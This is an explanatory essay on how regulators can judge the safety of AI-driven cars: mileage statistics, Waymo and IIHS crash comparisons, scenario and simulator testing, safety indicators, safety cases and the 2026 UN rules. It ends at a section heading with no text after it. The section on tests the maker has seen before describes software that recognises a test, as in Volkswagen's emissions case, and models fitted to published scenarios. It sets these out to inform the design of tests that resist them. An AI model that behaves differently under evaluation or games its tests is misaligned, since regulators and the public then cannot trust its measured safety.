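ITF recommends that governments ensure AI in vehicles "remains explainable", with designs that show how particular inputs led to particular decisions, so that known risks do not recur. In the same publication, it argues that authorities may do better not to make explainability central to their assessments. It would make explanation part of a broader system of accountability, in which companies are responsible for building AI that people can trust to work as intended and for quickly finding and correcting any harm it does. Authorities would start by requiring companies to report data on safety-relevant incidents.

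ITF describes a trade-off in which better-performing learning algorithms are harder to explain. But it also reports the view from its roundtable that accuracy and explainability need not conflict, and that industry should build models that are explainable from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. Such models could reveal a developer's trade secrets, so ITF suggests that an independent regulator or another third party might run investigations and disclose only what safety requires.

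The experiments of 2026 favour the argument for accountability, at least for now. A regulator who made approval depend on explanations would receive many maps and sentences, but couldn't reliably tell which were true and which were only plausible. Accountability requires less understanding of the system. If an end-to-end car hits someone pushing a bicycle, the regulator can require the company to retrain the model and show that the new version stops in that situation, even if nobody finds out what was wrong with the old one.

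It is harder to know which situations a repair covers when engineers retrain a system than when they edit its code. When Uber changed its software to keep an object's history, the change applied to everything the software tracked, including prams and wheelchairs, and an engineer could confirm this by reading the code. Retraining a system on scenes with bicycles may or may not help it stop for a person pushing a pram. The only way to find out is to test the new version on many scenes with prams, on the road or in simulation, and count how often it fails to stop.

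## How a regulator can measure how often the system fails

A regulator can count a system's failures without seeing inside it. An NHTSA official who can't find out why a driverless taxi pulled out in front of a motorcyclist can still compare how often such taxis hit people per mile with how often human drivers do over similar miles. But failures have to be common enough to count, and somebody has to record the miles as well as the crashes. The fleet in the record also has to resemble the one that will be on the road in the future.

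### How far a clean record goes

Deaths matter most and are the hardest to count. Take a fleet that has not yet had one. Let r be the death rate that the regulator wants to rule out, in deaths per mile. A system with exactly that rate gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − r. If each mile is independent of the others, it gets through n miles with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

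where the approximation is very close because r is tiny. The regulator picks a confidence level C, such as 95 per cent, and asks for enough miles that a system this bad would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the distance is three divided by the rate.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies an equivalent formula to American figures. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. That makes r equal to 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n equal to 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

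The 95 per cent means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers, which would cause about three deaths on average over that distance, would have a one in twenty chance of causing none. It is not the probability that the fleet is safer than people, so a regulator who had good reason to doubt the system beforehand should still have some doubt afterwards.

The distance is also a minimum. If one person dies along the way, the same confidence takes about 435 million miles, and after two deaths it takes about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only ruling out a higher one, would take about 8.8 billion miles and some 96 deaths. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale, at least for deaths and injuries. Injury rates are much easier to test, though. Human drivers have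 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could rule out that rate by driving just under 4 million miles without a reported injury.

In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini as saying that this reasoning assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If a fleet moves from Phoenix to a city with snow, or installs new software, the miles it has already driven are no longer fully reliable evidence of how often it will fail.

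### The miles that now exist

RAND's 275 million miles looked out of reach in 2016, when Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the web page where the company publishes its crash data, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo had reported 220.6 million three months earlier, so the fleet was adding almost 4 million miles a week and must have passed 275 million in July. If it has kept up that pace, it has now driven about 360 million.

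Figures for the industry as a whole are much less reliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that autonomous vehicles from all companies had driven about 300 million miles in the United States by the end of 2025. It divides Waymo's miles by the average of two guesses at Waymo's share, 49 and 68 per cent, but the second is a share of accident reports, not of miles.

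Passing 275 million miles does not settle whether the taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. The mileage needed depends on the human death rate, which varies from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At its 2022 figure of 1.34, about 224 million miles without a death would be enough. The national rate also includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers passenger cars on ordinary streets. And the formula assumes that nobody has died. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and doesn't publish them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison in the places where it drives.

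### What the crash counts show

Waymo's cars have already driven enough miles to measure how often less rare events happen. Its researchers published comparisons with human drivers at 7.1 million miles in 2024 and at 56.7 million in 2025. The first found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Overall, it found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By June 2026, Waymo's own page reported a 95 per cent reduction in crashes with a serious injury or a death.

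The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports.

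| Outcome | Source and driverless miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo, 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | Waymo, 271.3 million | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo, 271.3 million | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Police-reportable crash | IIHS, about 50 million | 203 | 64 | 68% | 60–76% |

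The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and differences. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, the usual method for rare events, and treat the human rate as known. This simplification makes little difference, since Waymo shows that the interval hardly changes once the human drivers in the comparison have covered more than 100 million miles. By luck, the three serious crashes could have been one or eight, so the 95 per cent reduction is imprecise. But even eight would be far below the 58 expected at the human rate, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference. The intervals don't account for mistakes in the human benchmark or in deciding which crashes count.

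The reduction in crashes varies by type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 8 injury crashes with motorcycles instead of 43. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes. Other drivers probably caused most of them. IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers do, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag instead of 13, too small a difference to rule out chance.

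Insurance claims show a similar result. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same postal areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury.

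### Whether the comparison is fair

Crash rates depend on the streets, so Waymo uses human data only from the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. This is much better than using a national average. But human crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo can't match the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. The comparison therefore understates the taxis' relative safety if they do a larger share of their driving at night than ordinary cars do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share. A regulator also can't use the results to judge how the taxis would do in a Minnesota winter or at motorway speed, because none of these cities gets much snow and the comparison excludes motorways.

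The human crash rate also varies more by location than Waymo's does. Across five areas, Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 65 per cent reduction in Los Angeles and a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, and the difference is mostly due to the human rate. IIHS, which counted police-reportable crashes instead of injuries, found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

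Human crashes are also under-reported. Companies have to report minor collisions that most people would never mention to the police. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of about 32 per cent of human injury crashes and at least 60 per cent of those that only damage property. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The national estimate may not hold in San Francisco, but even without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no correction for crashes that set off airbags or cause serious injuries.

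IIHS instead left the human figures alone and removed the taxi crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. Its researchers threw out hundreds of duplicate records, along with incidents off public roads or with the automation switched off. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes, from all companies, and kept 22 per cent. Because real people fail to report many crashes that a reasonable person would, the resulting 68 per cent probably understates the difference. That figure also depends on many small judgements, such as whether somebody who complained of pain and left the scene would have called the police. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), calls the method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

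A cruder mistake is to compare the taxis with human drivers' crashes per mile, which can make the taxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles, but official summaries usually give the rate of crashes.

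Most of this evidence about Waymo's cars comes from Waymo. The company responds that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download its list of crashes and match it with the reports it files with NHTSA. That is a good defence of the crash counts but a weaker one of the mileage, because even IIHS had to use Waymo's own figure. Still, a fleet that was no safer than human drivers would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82 per cent reduction. More seriously, no other company publishes its driverless miles, so nobody outside Zoox can calculate how often a Zoox car crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage and covers every company that reports. The mix can show a regulator that a fleet has unusually few intersection crashes for its total, but not whether that total is high or low for the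 miles driven.

Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures harder to interpret, because an empty taxi has nobody in it to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries. That seems convincing, though empty seats could still account for some of the injury reduction.

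The objection that I would expect to last longest is about the benchmark's ambition.

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a machine that beats it may still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Streetsblog USA calls the human average far too low a standard. The Swiss Re study partly addresses this problem by also comparing Waymo with drivers of newer cars, who are a safer group. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would be a better test, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

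UN Regulation No. 185 sets the higher standard that an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, each manufacturer is expected to explain how it has determined and applied the concept of a competent and careful driver. No crash statistics exist for such a driver, so authorities have to imagine one and compare the system with that imagined driver in particular situations.

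### Choosing a scenario

Scenario tests also help when there are too few deaths to measure a fatality rate. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what its system would have done. The system avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. An approval authority can use the same method before a fleet has any record, and the UN rules provide for tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

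A scenario starts as a short description, such as "a car cuts in from the right". Testers then set ranges for the speeds, the gap and the weather, and each run uses one value from every range. Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues, in *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment*, distinguish three ways of obtaining cases for simulation. Testers can replay real cases, change some details of real cases, or generate synthetic ones. Real crashes are certain to be realistic, but they mostly involve human drivers. An automated system will crash in different situations, because it never gets drowsy but sometimes mistakes a person with a bicycle for a vehicle. Synthetic cases can cover more situations, but some of these may never occur in traffic.

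Someone must also decide which crashes the system should have avoided, since no driver can avoid them all. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, discusses the standard in UN Regulation No. 157, a 2021 regulation on Level 3 systems. The regulation provides two models of a driver for three kinds of motorway event. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the ADS must avoid it too.

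Suppose a car is closing on a slower one at 10 metres per second, and the model driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 7.5 metres before he brakes and by another 6.7 metres while he slows to the other car's speed. He therefore needs a gap of at least 14.2 metres to avoid a crash, so an ADS that hits the car fails the test if the gap started at 20 metres, but not if it started at 12. The models in the regulation only brake, though a driver might also swerve. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) added evasive lane changes to one of them, which made the benchmark stricter, especially for rear-end collisions with a large difference in speed, so the choice of model affects how much an authority demands of an ADS.

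Results from such tests can be much more detailed than a pass or a fail. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested a driving system called Universe on 14 driving competencies. On one of them, it collided in 102 of 222 runs. Of the 120 runs without a collision, the researchers graded 104 as aggressive for the system's timing where the two paths crossed, and only the other 16 ended with a gap of several seconds. A regulator who looked only at collisions would have thought the system handled this situation well about half the time.

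The zero-event formula also works here, with runs in place of miles and the chance of failing a run in place of r. Fifty clean runs on a track rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean runs. If engineers have retrained a taxi to stop for people pushing bicycles, and the regulator wants to rule out the same failure rate for people pushing prams, she needs 3,000 different encounters with prams. No test track will stage that many, so most must be simulated on a computer.

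### Checking the simulator

A simulated pram is useful only if the system reacts to it as it would to a real one. As a basic check, the regulator can run the same scenario on a track and in the simulator, and compare when the car began to brake, how hard it braked and where it stopped. The comparison should include runs that the simulator's builders did not use for tuning, because a simulator can match the runs it was tuned on and still be wrong about others. The regulator also has to decide how much disagreement she can accept, which depends on how close the car comes to the pram. An error of half a metre hardly matters if the simulated car stops ten metres short, but if it stops forty centimetres short, the real car could hit the pram.

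A simulator can be accurate in one respect and poor in another. Engineers can model braking on a dry road very well, but camera images are harder to simulate, particularly for end-to-end systems, which use the whole image. *VLADriveBench* warns that unfamiliar simulated images probably weakened the models' vision, and the same warning applies to any approval test that uses such images. Other road users may be harder still. A simulated cyclist who follows a recorded path will ride into a taxi that a real cyclist would have avoided, while one who always gives way will hide the taxi's mistakes.

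A simulator's agreement with track tests also supports its results only for conditions like those on the track. If it matches daytime runs with a dummy pedestrian, that gives a regulator little reason to trust its results for a dark road in Tempe. Nobody can safely stage the crashes that interest a regulator most. Under the European Commission's type-approval rules for automated driving, tests are not enough for systems this complex, and the manufacturer must also provide documentation demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

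### Tests the maker has seen before

If an authority publishes its exact test scenarios, a manufacturer can prepare for them. It may cheat, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. A learned system can also become fitted to the test without any intent to cheat, if engineers add the published scenarios to the training data or keep whichever version of the model scores best on them. The score then improves more than the driving does. The car may stop for a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead, as in the test, but fail to stop for one who steps out 24 metres ahead.

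To keep manufacturers from training for specific test cases, a regulator can publish the kinds of scenario and the ranges, then draw the actual values at random after the manufacturer has fixed the version it is submitting. The manufacturer can still train for the test, but it has to train for the whole range, which is close to what the regulator wants. Random draws also allow valid statistical conclusions about the whole range. If a system passes all of 300 randomly drawn scenarios, the regulator can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails fewer than 1 per cent of the scenarios in that range.

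Scenario testing works only if the authority limits or counts a company's attempts. A system that fails 1 per cent of scenarios has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 of them without a failure. If the company can submit it twenty times with trivial changes, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once.

Most random draws produce easy cases, so testers usually draw difficult ones more often and then correct for this when they estimate the failure rate in ordinary traffic. But they can't correct for a situation that nobody included. If the ranges for pedestrians cover only people who cross at crosswalks, random draws will never produce someone crossing elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did.

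### Warnings before a crash

Once a fleet is on the road, a regulator can monitor it with *safety performance indicators*, which measure how safely a system is operating. Lagging indicators record outcomes such as crashes and injuries. Leading indicators record possible precursors, such as near misses or following too closely, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for crashes to find a problem. These precursors happen far more often than crashes, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles.

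Researchers have to test whether the precursors precede crashes. The European Commission did so in an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, using data from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars. The data contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The indicators included *distance headway*, the distance to the vehicle in front, and *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed. For example, a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. The two measures can give conflicting results. A car following three metres behind another at the same speed has a dangerously short headway, but it has no time to collision because the gap is not closing.

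The Commission measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, using the *area under the curve*, a score that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect indicator. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that if one crash and one stretch of normal driving are chosen at random, distance headway ranks the crash as more dangerous 88.3 per cent of the time.

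Those are good scores, but a score of 0.883 doesn't mean an alarm is right 88 per cent of the time. It is consistent with, for example, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of crashes and also flags 20 per cent of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, this threshold would raise about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it caught. The indicator would be useless for predicting a particular crash, but it could still be useful across a fleet. A regulator could see that the share of flagged driving had doubled since last month and ask the company why. The score also depends on when researchers take the measurement. In the last half-second before a rear-end crash, the distance between the vehicles is always short, but by then it is too late for a warning.

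A more serious difficulty is that SHRP2 studied human drivers. A person who follows closely may be impatient or inattentive, and is slow to react anyway. An ADS might keep the same distance and react much faster, or keep a perfect distance and fail to recognise a bicycle. TRL, a British transport research organisation, warns that regulators can't directly compare how often risky events occur in automated and conventional driving, because early driverless fleets cover far fewer miles. It calls for methods that adjust the data for each fleet's exposure to risk. Waymo's most common injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions in which the other driver, it seems, usually runs into the taxi. The taxi's distance to the car in front is a poor measure of that danger, and a company that braked more often to improve its headway score might make such crashes more likely.

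The Commission plans to extend its analysis to more datasets and to field data. A July 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have the UN guidance refer manufacturers to existing documents on such metrics, including SAE's J3237. Manufacturers would still have to choose and justify their indicators and thresholds. Before Waymo releases a version, it claims in a document called a safety case that its taxis are safe enough, and it doesn't use its crash record to establish this.

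## Safety cases and audits as a way of understanding

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, together with the evidence for it. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write them since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A regulator who can't interpret a driverless taxi's neural network, and doesn't want to wait years for enough crash data to judge its safety, can ask the company that makes it for a safety case. The company sets out its reasons for believing the taxi is safe, and the regulator looks for mistakes in them.

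A safety case needs an argument as well as test reports. *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes that the regulator receive evidence about the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the safety management behind them. The submission must also include a safety argument explaining why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Waymo's safety case, which Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), aims to show the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo breaks that aim down and sets acceptance criteria for the hazards in the taxi's driving behaviour, based on factors such as how badly a crash could hurt somebody, what role the taxi plays in the conflict, and whether its ADS is working properly.

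### Yielding to pedestrians at night

Suppose a company wants to run taxis at night on city streets with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. One small part of its safety case might look like this:

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | At night, the taxi fails to yield to a pedestrian in its path in fewer than 1 encounter in 500 | The two subclaims |
| Subclaim 1 | The software detects the pedestrian at least 40 metres away, except in fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 night encounters from the fleet's recordings, with no late detection |
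| Subclaim 2 | After detecting a pedestrian at that distance, the taxi stops in time, except in fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000 | Braking tests on a wet track, and 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure |

The argument connecting the rows is simple. A taxi that fails to yield has either detected the pedestrian too late or detected them in time and not stopped. The chance of failure therefore can't exceed the two chances added together:

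P(fails to yield) ≤ P(late detection) + P(does not stop after timely detection) < 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002

which is 1 in 500. The sum holds whether or not the two kinds of failure tend to happen on the same nights. By the zero-event formula, 3,000 clean encounters are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The 40 metres also make sense. At 50 kilometres per hour the taxi covers 7 metres during a half-second delay and another 24 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a wet road. That leaves 9 metres to spare.

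An assessor can challenge a safety case in several ways. She can dispute the evidence, for example by asking whether the simulator's pedestrians all wear pale clothing. She can look for a counterexample to a claim, such as a night when the taxi failed to stop for someone in a wheelchair. Or she can accept all the evidence and ask whether the claim follows from it. This last approach is often the most productive because the company's engineers have usually checked their figures more carefully than their reasoning.

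Here she asks how the company found its 3,000 encounters. An engineer replies that he searched the fleet's logs for every pedestrian the software had recorded at night. His search would find pedestrians the software noticed late, but would miss any it never noticed or mistook for a vehicle until the taxi had passed. The argument relies on the unwritten assumption that the log contains every pedestrian the taxis met. The numbers in the table are still correct, but they no longer support the first subclaim or the top claim.

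The company then has people watch a random selection of the raw night recordings without seeing the software's labels. They find 500 pedestrians in a taxi's path, and the software missed 10 of them. That is 2 per cent, twenty times the rate that the subclaim allows. Eight of those 10 were among the 24 pedestrians pushing a bicycle, a pram or a trolley, so the software missed a third of that group.

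The assessor found a dangerous fault without looking inside the network or waiting for a crash, but only because she thought to ask about the sample. If she had spent the afternoon on the braking tests instead, she would have accepted the argument. She also cannot easily express her remaining doubt as a number. If she has a 5 per cent doubt about each of two subclaims, she may have up to a 10 per cent doubt about the top claim. A full safety case can have hundreds of subclaims, and the sum of her doubts soon exceeds 100 per cent, which is useless as an upper limit.

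### The company behind the argument

An assessor who finds one badly chosen sample will wonder how many others there are. She can't check them all, so she examines how the company catches its own mistakes. A *safety management system* is the manufacturer's organised way of finding, reducing and monitoring risks over a product's life. To audit it, inspectors read records, interview staff and check whether people follow the company's procedures. In the pedestrian example, they might ask who outside the detection team reviewed the sample, how the company handled engineers' doubts about it, and who has the authority to delay a release. Before the Tempe crash, an auditor at Uber could have asked who had assessed the risk of reducing the operators in each car from two to one.

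An audit of this kind works much the same way whether the car has a modular system or a single end-to-end model. That helps explain an October 2026 proposal from the Netherlands, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, for an "AI management system". It would regulate AI in vehicles through a company's processes for handling data, developing and testing models, and controlling changes, without setting technical requirements for the models.

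The drawback is that auditors learn about the company and only indirectly about the car. A conscientious company can still build a taxi that doesn't recognise prams. Auditors may also check only that documents exist, which is quicker than finding out whether they have any effect. Two changes proposed in July 2026 to the guidance on the UN rules could move audits towards this kind of checking. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, one would delete the expectation that a manufacturer actively develop its staff's competence through structured training, and focus on whether training plans exist and are up to date. The other would replace a sentence about "effective" communication channels with one about the existence of such channels. The drafters wanted to streamline the text, and perhaps the regulation itself supports only these narrower checks. Still, an inspector who follows the new wording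 could approve a training plan even if staff had learned nothing from it.

### What the UN rules require

The rules that governments adopted in Geneva on 24 June 2026 combine the safety case with the audited management system. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) records that the United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour. The two regulations, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, share their technical content. An ADS must match a competent and careful human driver and be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. To show this, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the ADS's whole life, and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Its simulators and other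 test environments must meet credibility criteria, as UN News reports in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, and it must record data and report on safety once the cars are in use.

The manufacturer writes a separate safety case for each ADS feature, which gives an authority much of the information that an automation level leaves out. The safety case for the valet-parking car, which moves at walking pace, would cover children behind parked cars, and the one for the San Francisco taxi would cover left turns across traffic in the rain.

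The UN rules on automated driving systems contain few fixed test procedures. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech, explains that regulators audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. They may also run their own confirmatory tests.

Confirmatory tests are much more useful to an authority that has already looked for flaws in the safety case. An authority that knows nothing about the faulty sample might stage 30 night encounters with the ordinary mix of pedestrians. If the software misses 2 per cent of them, the authority has only a 45 per cent chance of seeing a failure. An assessor who suspects that the software misses people who are pushing things can instead stage 10 encounters with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The software misses a third of such people,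 so she has a 98 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Ten well-chosen runs can therefore show that a claim is false, even when supporting it would take thousands.

The two UN texts differ in legal effect. No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, and Inside Global Tech describes regulations of this kind as non-binding templates. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text at home. If a member finds that it can't, it gives the UN forum written reasons. The approval authority always reads the safety case under No. 185, but under No. 26 the reader may be an assessor whom the government designates,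 depending on the country. China's delegate said in January that China's own regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to UNECE session reports.

A safety case is harder to assess when two companies each hold part of the evidence. Many carmakers will buy their driving system from a supplier, so the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered whether an authority could approve an ADS as a separate unit, as already happens with tyres and lamps. In their October 2026 paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, they expect this to avoid repeated assessments when several vehicle types use the same system. They also warn that requirements would be difficult to split, that companies might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. In the pedestrian example, the supplier would vouch for detection at 40 metres and the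 carmaker for the brakes. If the carmaker later fitted the system to a heavy van that needs 45 metres to stop, the van would hit a pedestrian detected at 40 metres even though both companies' claims could be true.

### Adopted unless a fifth of the members object

No. 185 can enter into force only after a six-month period in which members of the 1958 agreement can object. That period began with the notification of 30 July, after the vote in June, and ends on 30 January 2027. If more than one-fifth of the countries that were members on the notification date have objected by then, the regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force on that day, according to the United Nations notification. It won't apply in countries that have objected, or in countries that have agreed to it but given notice that they don't intend to apply it from that day. UN News expected the rules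 to take effect about a month after the vote, which was too early for No. 185.

On 5 December 2026, members had eight weeks left to object, and there was no public sign that any had done so. The text will very probably pass, because silence counts as consent and the European Union and Japan have backed it.

Authorities may have to apply the UN regulation on automated driving systems before its official guidance is final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes the draft guidance as a table that sets the legal text beside explanations and examples, including some for safety cases and confirmatory tests. By July, experts had worked through nearly 60 requests to change it. They planned to submit it to the UN vehicle forum in November for adoption in March 2027, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect. An authority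 that receives an application in February will presumably use the draft. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not the "definitive validation of this technology".

### Whose careful driver?

The UN rules require the company in the pedestrian example to match a competent and careful human driver, but they don't specify how often such a driver fails to yield at night, so the company had to get its figure of 1 in 500 from somewhere else. Governments have found that they interpret "competent and careful human driver" differently. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance that recognises two types of approach, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour. The version that experts discussed in July, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, treats the careful driver as a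 general concept. It lets manufacturers use either approach or a combination, without presuming that any of these options is better.

Whether an automated car passes can depend on whether the manufacturer compares its outcomes with those of a reference driver or checks its behaviour against a list of what careful drivers do. Suppose a van is parked beside the road at night, and a pedestrian steps out from behind it 20 metres ahead. A careful driver has slowed to 40 kilometres per hour because of the van. She takes a second to react, brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared and stops after 19.3 metres, just short of the pedestrian. An automated taxi that hasn't slowed down arrives at 50 kilometres per hour, reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes equally hard and stops after 15.6 metres. The taxi does better than the careful driver on outcomes, but it fails the check against the list, which would surely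 include slowing down beside a van that could hide somebody.

Both readings are defensible. It would be odd to make a machine imitate precautions that people take only because their reactions are slow. But the taxi's result depends entirely on reacting in 0.2 seconds. If the software takes a full second to recognise someone with a pram, the taxi will hit them at speed, whereas the driver who slowed down has some protection against her own mistakes.

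A country that prefers one reading may also end up with cars approved under the other, because members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. Under the guidance, manufacturers are expected to account for national differences, which should help with matters such as local traffic law. But the guidance gives an authority no grounds for ruling that another authority chose the wrong approach.

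Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, accepts the careful driver as a general idea but considers it insufficient without objective criteria. In its comments to NHTSA, it asks how equivalence would be measured in practice, both by the manufacturer that has to certify it and by the agency that may later have to check it. Under the UN approach, the manufacturer proposes a measure and the authority decides whether it is convincing. This allows a sensible measure for each kind of vehicle, but it also lets the company being examined help set the standard it must meet.

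### Requirements without an assessment

In September 2026, three months after the vote, the United Kingdom circulated a list of mismatches in No. 185 between the requirements, in sections 6 and 7, and the methods for assessing compliance, in section 8. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British paper lists requirements with no specific assessment, assessments with no corresponding requirement, and other cases where the two don't correspond directly. The United Kingdom asked whether governments should keep section 8 as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into other sections or remove it.

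Some of this is ordinary tidying of a long text that many delegations wrote over several years. But a requirement without an assessment creates a problem in a regime that relies on judgement. One authority might accept a paragraph in the safety case as proof, while another demands a track test, and each could maintain that it had followed the regulation. When there is an assessment without a requirement, an authority may examine a manufacturer on something the manufacturer has no clear duty to do.

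According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed making the provisions on management-system audits more uniform and adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The group that will handle such amendments has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. In the meantime, authorities can compare their practice at a workshop that first met in October 2026.

### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

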